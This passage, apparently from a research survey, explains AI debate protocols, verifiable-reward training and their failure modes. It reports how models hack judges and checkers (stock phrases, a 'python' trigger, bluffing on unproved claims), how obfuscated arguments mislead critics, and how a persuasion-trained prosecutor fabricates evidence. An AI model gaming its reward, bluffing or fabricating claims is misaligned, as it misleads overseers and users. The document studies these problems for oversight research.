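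Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The proposer adds 33 multiples of 3 to 20 multiples of 5 and answers 53. Without a critic, the judge accepts this answer in six of eight votes. A critic would point out that 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 appear in both lists, so the total should be 47. If the proposer had instead answered 47 and the critic had objected that there are seven overlaps, the proposer could list all six and challenge the critic to name a seventh.

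| Proposer's answer | Critic | Votes for proposer | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 (wrong) | None | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | – |
| 47 (right) | None | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | – |
| 53 (wrong) | Shows the double counting | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 47 (right) | Makes a false objection | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

Without a critic, the right answer earns 0.125 more than the wrong one. With a critic, the difference is 0.75, so training pushes much harder towards the right answer, even though neither reward formula contains the correct answer, 47. But if a gullible judge had given the false objection all eight votes, 47 would have earned nothing while 53 still earned 0.125, and training would have pushed the proposer towards the wrong answer.

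The judging criteria also affect the incentives. Kenton and colleagues wrote a judge prompt for a version where only the proposer speaks. The proposer wins if its original final answer is correct, and the absent critic wins otherwise. The judge must ignore persuasive language. It must also count a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced outside result without proving it, because the proposer might cite a theorem that doesn't exist.

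### Assigned and chosen sides

Many experiments assign sides, so that one model must defend the true answer and the other a false one. Irving and colleagues did this in their experiment with digits. Assigning sides works well in a test, because if an honest player beats every liar, honesty is the winning strategy. It is less suited to training, because a model that never chooses its answer gets no reward for choosing the right one and spends half its time practising how to defend false ones.

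Irving and colleagues wanted a game in which no player has to lie to the human, so they let both players choose what to argue for, even if they choose the same thing. A proposer that picks its own answer can always do better by switching from an answer it can't defend to one it can, so the reward shapes the answer as well as the argument.

In the original symmetric game, both players could give the right answer, and neither would have to mislead anyone. In the proposer-critic form, only the proposer chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly on 80 of 100 questions with two possible answers each, it defends a false answer in 20 debates, and the critic has to attack a correct answer in the other 80. The amount of misleading argument may be just as large as with assigned sides, where one model argues for a falsehood in all 100 debates. But most of it comes from the critic, and the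 developer intends to use only the proposer's answers.

Forced disagreement has another drawback when the judge is weak. In the theoretical model of *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), debate always leaves the two sides opposed, so the outcome depends entirely on the judge. If the judge does little better than a coin toss, the verdicts will be about that accurate. The paper proposes letting the two models reach agreement instead, and proves that sufficiently well-calibrated models would usually agree on the correct answer.

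### Doubly-efficient debate

The critic in the prime-counting example had to know which half of the range contained the error. Irving and colleagues' theory made this possible by assuming that both players had unlimited computing power. Real models have limits, and an honest player might need exponentially more steps than it could take.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that an honest player can win with a realistic amount of work. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge does far less. Completeness here means that an honest debater convinces the judge of a true claim more than half the time, whatever its opponent does, and soundness means that a dishonest debater convinces the judge of a false claim less than half the time, however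 much computing power it has.

Their motivating example is a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and reading every draft closely would be far too expensive. The proposer writes out its full reasoning, the critic picks out a step it considers wrong, and a person examines only that step, so the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the contract. For a computation with T steps that needs S units of memory, they prove that the debaters do T log T work and the verifier does S log T, up to constant factors. They also extended the results to human judgments that vary at random, and formally proved the main theorem for that case in Lean.

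The work also gives a theoretical reason for having an opponent. The well-known results about checking a single prover assume a precisely defined task. They fail for computations that consult a black box, and human judgment is a black box because one can question it but not inspect it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that competition between provers makes efficient checking possible again. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since developed single-prover protocols for computations of this kind, so an opponent isn't always necessary, but these protocols need extra structure. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes two conditions under which they work. One is that the result must stay the same even if a small share of the human judgments is corrupted.

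Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep the critic after training and trust an answer only if the critic finds no fault with it. Their method is demanding because the proposer must write out an argument so complete that a person could, with enough time, check all of it. For a large program, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

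In a recursive debate, like the one about primes, the debaters don't have to write everything out, because the proposer breaks a claim into parts and the critic chooses which part to pursue. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described in 2020 how a dishonest proposer can exploit this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with one of her examples.

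Let x be the product of two very large secret primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors, and much of modern encryption relies on this. The proposer claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Exactly one of these statements is false. The critic has run the test and knows that the argument is wrong somewhere, but it would have to find the factor to pick the right range. If it guesses, it has one chance in ten of being right, and the proposer then divides the chosen range into ten more. After five rounds, the critic has one chance in 100,000 of having guessed correctly every time.

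The proposer doesn't know where the factor is either, so even a fully honest debater with the same abilities couldn't find it. The problem also appeared in earlier experiments with debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to turn the critic into an estimator, which gives a probability that each part of the argument is true. The proposer, which they call the prover, chooses a part to pursue and marks the estimator's probability for it as too high or too low. The prover, which built the argument, therefore has to find a flaw in it, and the estimator wins if neither player can find one.

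The rounds count down to 0. In round k, the prover's reward is

ρ^(−k) · a · (m − p)

where p is the estimator's probability for the current claim and a is the prover's verdict on it: 1 for too low, −1 for too high and 0 for about right. To get m, the protocol draws a set of true-or-false answers for the parts from the estimator's own probabilities. If those answers make the claim true, m is 1; otherwise it is 0. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of m. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. The prover therefore gains by spotting places where the estimator contradicts itself or, at the end, the human. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so that an honest prover can recover at the end whatever a dishonest estimator took from it earlier. The prover also gets a small reward at the start for agreeing with the estimator's first guess about the whole question.

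In the factoring example, the estimator assigns a probability of 0 to x being prime. Its other probabilities are based on exactly one of the ten ranges containing a factor, with each range equally likely, so each claim of "no factor here" gets a probability of 0.9. These probabilities are consistent. Whichever range the prover picks probably contains no factor, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover uses the same trick on the next split, the error is at most 0.01. The prover gains almost nothing from the false argument, even though nobody has found the factor.

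The estimator could also cast a little doubt on each part of a correct argument, so the honest prover is safe only if its argument can tolerate some doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property ρ-stability. Suppose each part of an argument has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has a probability of at most ρε of being overturned, for every ε and however the errors are correlated, so an argument with a smaller ρ tolerates more doubt.

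They illustrate this with a claim that most studies support a drug. If 66 of 99 studies do, at least 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If those 17 are chosen at random, each supporting study has about a one in four chance of being wrong, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, a single error among them overturns the majority, and ρ is 50. An argument with ten steps, all of which must be true, has a ρ of 10.

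If an honest prover has a stable argument whose parts it can answer, its expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, where d is the depth of the debate. For any dishonest prover, some estimator using comparable computing effort keeps the average reward below this level by an amount that depends on how often the prover is wrong. A developer could therefore tell from the average reward whether training had worked. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as the safe choice because arguments that depend on very precise human judgments deserve suspicion.

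The soundness guarantee holds only on average across questions, so the prover may still get away with lies on a few. The computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q) for an argument with q parts, which is about a billion for ten parts. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. The July 2026 revision corrects the definition so that it limits the overall probability of error in each part.

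### Objecting to fragile arguments

Li and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the correction, use a simpler rule to get stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. After the proposer breaks a claim into parts, the critic may either choose a part to pursue or try to show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the critic succeeds in showing this, the proposer loses.

This rule lets the critic find lies by random sampling, without knowing where they are. If the proposer says that 66 of 99 papers support a false claim, at least 17 of the 66 statements must be lies, so a random pick finds one about a quarter of the time. If the debate has three such levels, one run catches the lie with a probability of about 1 in 64, and 300 runs catch it more than 99% of the time. An exhaustive check would cover nearly a million statements. If the proposer relies on only 50 of the 99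 papers, sampling is impractical, but the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive.

Under this protocol, honesty is each player's best strategy on every question, whatever the other player does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator has to fit its strategy to the prover it faces. Li and colleagues expect the stronger property to make training more stable, but their paper contains no training runs.

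They also prove that the method can't be improved much. If the most robust available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d queries. This limits the value of debate for long chains of reasoning. A proof with 1,024 steps, divided in half ten times, has ρ = 2 and d = 10, so debate needs about 1,024 queries and saves nothing over reading every step, even though a critic that knew where the error was could reach it in ten rounds. Debate is therefore most useful when evidence is plentiful and overlapping, and least useful when everything depends on one hidden step.

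### Judges with blind spots

All these protocols end with a human judgment, which the theory treats as correct. Occasional random errors do limited harm, because repeating the debate averages them out. Consistent errors are worse, since a debater can learn where they are. Suppose a judge answers 99% of simple questions correctly and an argument divides into thousands of them. The judge would seldom get a randomly chosen question wrong, but a debater that controls the choice can pick one the judge will get wrong.

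*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) is a theoretical paper on this problem. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, it shows that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win and argues that diverse juries could reduce the risk. Irving and colleagues had also suggested a majority vote among several judges.

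Condorcet's jury theorem, as stated in *The doctrinal paradox* (2018), holds that if jurors decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the jury grows. With eleven such jurors, each right 70% of the time on every question, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

This result fails when jurors share blind spots. Suppose every juror is always right on half the questions but right only 40% of the time on the other half. Each juror is right 70% of the time on average. On the hard half, however, a majority of eleven jurors is right only about 25% of the time, so the jury's overall accuracy falls to 62%, below that of a single juror. If a debater can steer the debate towards the hard half, the jury would be right only about 25% of the time. Adding jurors helps only if they err on different questions,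 and adding more with the same blind spot lowers the jury's accuracy further.

Language models seem to make poor jurors because their errors tend to coincide. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between errors in repeated judgments by the same model, where 1 means that the errors always coincide. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Carro and colleagues tested panels on debates. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human panels from 46% before the debate to 65% after it, but no panel design significantly improved the accuracy of language models.

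### Learning what the judge accepts

The theory described so far shows that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training will find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this learning problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They also doubt the complexity results' assumption that a model's advantage over people lies mainly in raw computation. They think a model is more likely to have learned facts about the world that people haven't.

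In their setting, the debaters know a set of possible judges but not what the actual judge will accept. In each round they see a new question, the proposer answers, the two debate, and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody ever tells them the correct answer. Success means the proposer makes few mistakes in total.

Lechner and colleagues prove that in some specially constructed cases, debaters that compete never learn the right answers, while debaters that cooperate learn them after a constant number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments for what the verdict will teach them about the judge, but a debater trying to win the current round may have no reason to do so. The result doesn't show that competition usually fails, but it undercuts the assumption that a game with an honest equilibrium is automatically a good way to train.

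A single wrong verdict from the judge can also cause many mistakes by the learner. For any constant d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct problems that a learner can master with d mistakes when every verdict is right, but that force on the order of d × k mistakes when k verdicts are wrong. If d is 20, ten wrong verdicts could therefore lead to around 200 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each round, a good algorithm's error rate approaches the share of labels that are wrong. In debate, the learner's error rate may stay well above the judge's, however long training continues.

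## The case for paying only for what a checker confirms

Debate and prover-verifier games both base the reward on a judge's verdict, and a skilful argument can mislead the judge. Another approach rewards the model only when a mechanical checker confirms its answer, proof or evidence, so training does not reward it for sounding confident.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model is rewarded only for output that a checker confirms. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that RLVR now underlies most open reasoning models. The reward takes little computation and needs no human judgment during training. Its main attraction here is soundness, since some checkers are mathematically proven to reject every argument for a false claim.

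### Final answers and certificates

The simplest checker compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and ignores the reasoning. This is the usual reward in maths training, and debate experiments use it as an upper reference point. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company DeepSeek, reports that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs and often judge incorrect proofs to be valid. The method also can't be used to train models to prove a given theorem, since there is no final answer to check.

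A certificate gives a stronger guarantee. It is a piece of data that passes a fixed test only if the claim is true. Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and offers the numbers −3 and 7 as its certificate. The checker confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. If the model had claimed 7, which also divides both numbers, it could not have found a certificate, because adding multiples of 1,071 and 462 always gives a multiple of 21.

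By contrast, a reader might accept a persuasive explanation for 21 because it names the right algorithm and sets out the steps neatly, but an explanation for 7 could do that too.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this difference. A "self-proving" model gives an answer and then proves it to a fixed verification program, in one message or through a series of questions and replies. The model has a high probability of answering correctly and proving it on inputs drawn from a given distribution, but Amit and colleagues require the verifier to be sound on every input, whichever model is trying to convince it. The model may fail on an unusual input, but the user then sees a failed proof instead of a convincing wrong answer.

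Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. A third-party summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* gives a success rate of 96% for the best training method. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the verifier here checks each answer when the model is in use, whereas prover-verifier games have mainly been used for training. The drawback is that someone must design the verifier by hand. Hammond and Adam-Day give this as the main difference from their own work, in which the verifier learns its task.

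### Cited evidence

Few factual claims have certificates, but a program can still check whether a model found the right sources. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained models to verify claims by searching a trusted collection of text up to three times. The model labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and lists the passages it relied on.

The reward has three parts. A correct label earns 2 and a correctly formatted response earns 1. The evidence reward is the number of passages in both the model's list and the reference list, divided by the number in either, so it is at most 1. He and colleagues then multiply the label reward by a validity weight. For a claim whose true label is "supported" or "refuted", the weight is 1 if the model cites every required passage, 0.5 if it cites more than half of them, and 0 otherwise.

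Suppose a claim has three required passages and the format is always correct:

| Label | Passages cited | Weighted label reward | Evidence reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | All three | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Correct | All three and three irrelevant ones | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Correct | Two of the three | 1 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Correct | One of the three | 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Wrong | All three | 0 | 1 | 2 |

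A model that guesses the right label after finding one passage earns less reward than a model that finds all the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion. In results reported by He and colleagues, label accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points and the evidence score rose by up to 150%. They also varied the parts of the reward and found that the validity weight prevented reward hacking.

The checker only compares passage identifiers with a list that people prepared. It doesn't test whether a passage supports the claim, so it would reject good evidence that the list omits. The researchers also removed about 30% of their examples, keeping only claims for which GPT-4o gave exactly the right label and evidence, which probably left out many ambiguous ones. The validity weight doesn't apply when the true label is "not enough information", because such claims often have no explicit evidence. A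 model can therefore receive the full label reward on them without searching properly.

### A trained grader can be persuaded again

Most mathematical proofs are in ordinary language, which a proof checker can't read. Shao and colleagues trained a language model to grade them. They collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The grader's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematician's.

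A grader could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while listing flaws that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws existed and justified the score. Adding its rating to the reward raised the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, without changing the accuracy of the scores.

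They then trained a model to write proofs and assess its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the grader's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. The self-assessment scores well if it agrees with the grader and gives good reasons. If the grader gives a proof 0, the model still gets 0.24 for accurately describing the flaws, but 0 for claiming the proof is perfect.

The formula rewards a model for admitting errors the grader finds, but the incentive reverses when the grader misses an error. Suppose the grader gives a flawed proof a score of 1. A model that also calls the proof perfect can earn the full reward of 1. A model that admits a fatal flaw disagrees with the grader, so it loses the self-assessment reward and earns 0.76.

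Such errors can also enter the grader's training data. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the human experts. It ran many analyses of each proof and labelled the proof correct if none found a flaw that the meta-verifier confirmed. If every analysis missed a subtle flaw, the next grader would learn to accept it. Shao and colleagues checked the automatic labels against expert judgment and report that they agreed well.

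Experts judged that the final system trained with this method had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. To get these results, the system generated 64 proofs per problem, ran 64 analyses of each and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Other comparisons in the paper, including one with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are weaker evidence because they relied on DeepSeek's own grader. None of the tests used a model trained to deceive the grader.

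Other studies show that language-model graders can fail badly. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which judges accepted a single symbol, or a stock opening phrase with no solution after it, as correct, even though they had the correct answer to compare with. The average false-positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. In one training run against a vulnerable judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

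### When a bluff pays

Many checkers can confirm only one of two opposite claims. A single failing test can prove that a program has a bug, but passing tests can't prove that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study what happens when training rewards both claims anyway. In their code task, a model can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, or answer "correct" with no justification, which is a bluff if the program is buggy.

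Most of their experiments use Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules, as a controlled substitute for code. The model must determine whether a goal follows from the facts. It supports "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a list of everything that follows, which must not include the goal. To imitate the code task, the researchers chose to give a reward of b for "derivable" even without a valid proof. A valid refutation receives a reward of r.

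| Truth | "Derivable", valid proof | "Derivable", no valid proof | "Underivable", valid list | "Underivable", no valid list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable | 1 | b | Impossible | 0 |
| Underivable | Impossible | b | r | 0 |

The checker's result depends only on the column. In the second column, the model claims "derivable" but its proof fails. The goal may be derivable and the proof mistaken, or the goal may be underivable and the model bluffing. Only someone who knows whether the goal is derivable can tell these cases apart, so a reward based only on the checker's result must be the same for both. If that reward is zero, an honest model gets no credit for a true claim it failed to prove. If it is b, every bluff gets b.

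Suppose the reward is 0.2 for a bluff, 1 for a valid refutation and 0 for a failed one. A model whose refutations succeed 10% of the time averages 0.1 by trying honestly, so bluffing gets it more reward. At a success rate of 30%, trying averages 0.3. The two are equal at 20%, and honest attempts get more reward only above that rate.

This comparison matters because the training algorithm, GRPO, reinforces answers that score above the average of the group sampled for a problem. In a group of four bluffs and four refutations, where each refutation has a 30% chance of success, the expected average score is 0.25. The refutations' expected score is 0.05 above that average, and the bluffs' is 0.05 below.

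If p is the chance that a refutation succeeds, honesty earns more reward on average when pr > b. Penalizing failed refutations raises the success rate needed. With r = 1 and b = 0.2, if a failed refutation scored −0.2 instead of 0, a model would need to succeed more than a third of the time, since p − 0.2(1 − p) exceeds 0.2 only when p is above 1/3.

Bottman and Oblomkov also prove that if a reward of this kind is higher for valid certificates than for failed ones, it can make bluffing the better choice on only one side. The reward can be higher for an unproved "derivable" than for an unproved "underivable", or the reverse.

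### Training near the threshold

The rule predicts that a model will stay honest if pr/b starts above 1 and end up bluffing if it starts below. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, measuring honesty as the share of underivable goals that the model labeled underivable. For comparison, they trained some models with a "lottery" that rewarded refutations at random, at the model's initial success rate. The average reward started out the same, but getting better at refutation earned nothing extra.

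The table gives the final honesty of a model whose refutations initially succeeded 77% of the time. Where there were several runs, it gives the range.

| Starting pr/b | Honesty with the checker | Honesty with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 35% and 76% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68% to 85% | 0% to 1% |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

No run in which the ratio started above 1 collapsed, on Datalog or on the other tasks. When the ratio started slightly below 1, bluffs initially crowded out refutations, but the model also got better at refutations because the checker rewarded only valid ones. The outcome depended on which happened faster. In the runs that started at 0.95, the model's success rate rose to 86% or 87%, which pushed the ratio above 1 before refutations had died out. Under the lottery, the success rate did not improve, and every run that started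 below 1 collapsed.

The collapsed models still represented the difference between derivable and underivable goals, but their answers no longer reflected it. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to tell the two kinds of goal apart. In ten collapsed models, the same classifier still ranked a derivable goal above an underivable one 92% to 99% of the time.

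Raising the reward for refutations does not fully solve the problem. On the code task, a model trained at a ratio of 3 flagged 93% of buggy programs but recognised only 45% of correct ones, down from 80% before training. At a ratio of 2, it flagged 74% and recognised 79%. The two verdicts are linked inside the model, so training it strongly to call faulty programs "buggy" also makes it more likely to call working ones "buggy". The reverse can happen too. At a ratio of 1.25, the model learned to say "correct" on working programs so quickly that the share of buggy programs it flagged fell from 66% to zero, and had recovered only to 39% when training ended.

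An "I don't know" option creates a similar problem. The researchers gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a school maths problem, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so answering and saying "I don't know" would earn the same average reward at a penalty of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. At four times that penalty, the model answered "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

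Bottman and Oblomkov suggest rewarding valid refutations generously at first and reducing the reward once the model's success rate has risen. On harder Datalog problems, they first trained a model by rewarding it only for valid certificates. After they switched it to a less generous reward, its honesty stayed at 67% or higher and ended between 78% and 82%. Models trained on the less generous reward from the start ended between 20% and 47%.

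The strict version of the checker view, which rewards only valid certificates, also did well where it was possible. Honesty stayed between 90% and 99.5%. But this version requires a certificate for each verdict. If the code reward gave nothing for "correct", no answer about a working program could be rewarded, and the reward would not discourage the model from calling the program buggy. The exact thresholds also need more testing, since each code setting had one run and many of the Datalog settings had only one or two.

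### When the checker is wrong

A checker can still have bugs and gaps. Gupta and Joshi distinguish false negatives, where it rejects correct answers, from false positives, where it accepts incorrect ones. Programs that match maths answers mostly produce false negatives, for example by treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Test suites for code tend to produce false positives. In another study, 28.5% of the software tasks sampled had tests that an attacker passed with an incorrect patch.

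On the maths benchmark MATH-500, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. A language-model verifier wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct answers and wrongly accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. The rule-based checker therefore rewarded correct answers 89.6 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, compared with 50.2 points for the language-model verifier. A smaller gap gives a weaker learning signal, and if the gap falls below zero, training pushes the model towards wrong answers.

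Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. One study reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, and the model reached 72.0% accuracy on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. In a different experiment on arithmetic, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. The model could exploit this error by learning to write "python", whereas it can't learn to trigger random errors. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

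Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a developer can't tell whether some accepted answers are wrong, even from a complete record of the model's answers and the checker's verdicts. The record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. The proof assumes that the developer has no other information about correctness.

Their experiment with a small language model shows how large the gap between accepted and correct answers can become. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, answers that exploited the checker and answers the checker would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of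 answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

The remedy was to audit whether some of the accepted answers were actually correct and use the results to adjust training. With every accepted answer audited, 97.2% of answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when only a quarter were audited. So a flawed checker may be usable if someone can label a sample of the answers it accepts, although every exploit in this task had the same form, which makes a sample unusually informative.

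### Correct verdicts and failed proofs

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines labels with a proof checker so that a model can get credit for a true claim it failed to prove. The models classify a statement as true, false or unknown from a set of premises. For each problem, the model argues for all three answers in turn and attempts a Lean proof for "true" and for "false".

The reward for each of these two arguments has one part for a correct verdict, one for a valid proof, and one for consistency between the verdict, the proof and the final answer. Suppose the model argues that a statement is true and gives "true" as its final answer, but its proof fails. If the statement is true, the argument earns credit only for the verdict. If the statement is false, it earns nothing. Because their training problems have labels, Chen and colleagues can tell these two cases apart, which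 a checker alone can't do in Bottman and Oblomkov's table.

They also do not treat failed proofs as evidence that a statement is unknown. Two failures may just mean the model is bad at writing proofs. The argument for "unknown" therefore earns no proof reward, and the checker cannot detect when it is wrong.

The full system answered 96.5% of test questions correctly with Qwen3-8B, but checking proofs during training accounts for little of the gain. Translating the problems into Lean raised accuracy from 80.7% to 90.0% before any reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct final answers raised it to 92.7%, while random rewards raised it to 91.9%. Adding separate rewards for each argument brought accuracy to 93.7%. The rest of the gain came from letting the model use Lean's error messages to repair failed proofs at test time.

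### Claims without checkers and proofs without readers

The most serious limit is that many claims have no checker, such as the claim that a legal argument is sound or a research plan is promising. Developers who extend verifiable rewards to medicine or open-ended writing usually have a language model grade answers against a list of criteria, which reintroduces a judge that can be fooled. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained against a weak judge of medical answers. Of the criteria the judge newly credited, the share it credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% as training went on.

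Defenders can reply that a checker is useful even when it covers only part of a task. When no answer key exists, for example, a developer can train a model on its own most common answer, but this often reinforces mistakes that many of its answers share. Gupta and Joshi report a method that used the most common answer only if the proof checker Lean accepted a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56 it averaged when trained on true answers.

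Lean's check is limited too, since it confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question. An audit of five collections of formal problems, which Gupta and Joshi also cite, produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. In the VeriLogic experiments, the share of translations that Lean accepted rose from 58.0% to 99.6% as the model repaired its errors. Lean's acceptance shows only that a translation is well formed, so some of the accepted translations may still have misstated the original question.

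A small Lean proof from *VeriLogic* shows how checking differs from reading. The problem gives seven premises in English and asks whether a man called Elian has bad taste. Elian appreciates culture, people who appreciate culture travel, and travellers become experienced, so Elian is experienced. If he is experienced, he can't be both sophisticated and unrefined. He is sophisticated, so he must be refined. He also either is unrefined or has good taste, so he has good taste, and the last premise rules out his having bad taste as well.

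The Lean version needs nine declarations to introduce Elian and his possible properties, and seven more for the premises, before the proof begins. A reader who trusts Lean can skip the proof but still has to check the declarations against the English. If the translation had left out the word "not" in one premise, Lean could still have certified a conclusion that the English sentences don't support.

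At this size, anyone who learns the notation can follow the proof too. When a proof is thousands of lines long, a reader may be certain that the theorem is true without knowing why. The reward doesn't prevent this, because a tangled proof that passes gets the same reward as a clear one. When Kirchner and colleagues trained for correctness alone, the solutions likewise became hard to read. That may not matter to a user who needs only a true theorem or a working program, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the idea or an engineer who has to maintain the program also needs an explanation. Another model could write one, but Lean would have checked only the formal proof, so the reader would again have to judge whether a persuasive explanation was correct.

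## The case that training makes false arguments equally convincing

Training against a judge reinforces whatever changes the judge's verdict, regardless of what the designer intends. Confident wording, neat structure, precise figures, quotations and an early answer to the obvious objection can all change it, and a model can supply these for a false claim as well as a true one. A true claim can survive any check, but this affects the reward only if the judge is able to check. Sceptics therefore expect training to make all of a model's arguments more convincing without helping the judge tell which ones are true.

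### The strength of true and false cases

A simple model, invented for illustration and not fitted to any data, makes this claim exact. Suppose a judge compares an argument for the true answer, of strength h, with an argument for a false answer, of strength d. The judge picks the true side with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(h − d)))

so only the difference between the strengths matters. A second judge hears one argument at a time, and half of the arguments it hears are true. It accepts an argument of strength s with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − 0.5))). The 0.5 is its threshold, the strength at which it is equally likely to accept or reject.

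| Effect of training | h | d | Accuracy when comparing | Accuracy hearing one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0 | 73% | 62% |
| Both sides gain 2 | 3 | 2 | 73% | 55% |
| True side gains 2, false side gains 1 | 3 | 1 | 88% | 65% |
| True side gains 1, false side gains 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |

When both sides become more persuasive by the same amount, a judge that compares them performs as well as before, but a judge given only one side performs worse. The second judge accepts 92% of true arguments instead of 62%, and 82% of false ones instead of 38%. Raising its threshold by 2 would restore the original rates, but without correctness labels there is no way to tell how much more persuasive the arguments have become.

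The difference between the two gains is therefore what matters, and persuasion without an opponent is the worse case. Supporters of debate expect the true side to gain more, because lies should be harder to defend. Sceptics reply that the reward does not favour the true side. At the starting point in the table, adding 0.1 to an argument's strength makes the one-sided judge about 2 percentage points more likely to accept it, whether it is true or false. A model that argues for both true and false claims will improve whichever arguments are easier to improve. The illustration leaves out rebuttal, which could lower d directly.

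### Persuasion with no opponent

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model almost entirely for persuasion, using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. The model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence for each case. Another language model played the juror and gave its probability of conviction after each of the prosecutor's three messages. The reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. It didn't depend on whether the defendant was guilty, and nobody argued for the defence.

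Before training, a Qwen3-4B prosecutor raised a juror's probability of conviction by 49 percentage points from a starting point of 10%. After 100 training steps, the increase was 86 points, and the prosecutor made up more than six claims per trial, up from about one. The trained model also made up more claims in two settings it had not trained on, selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

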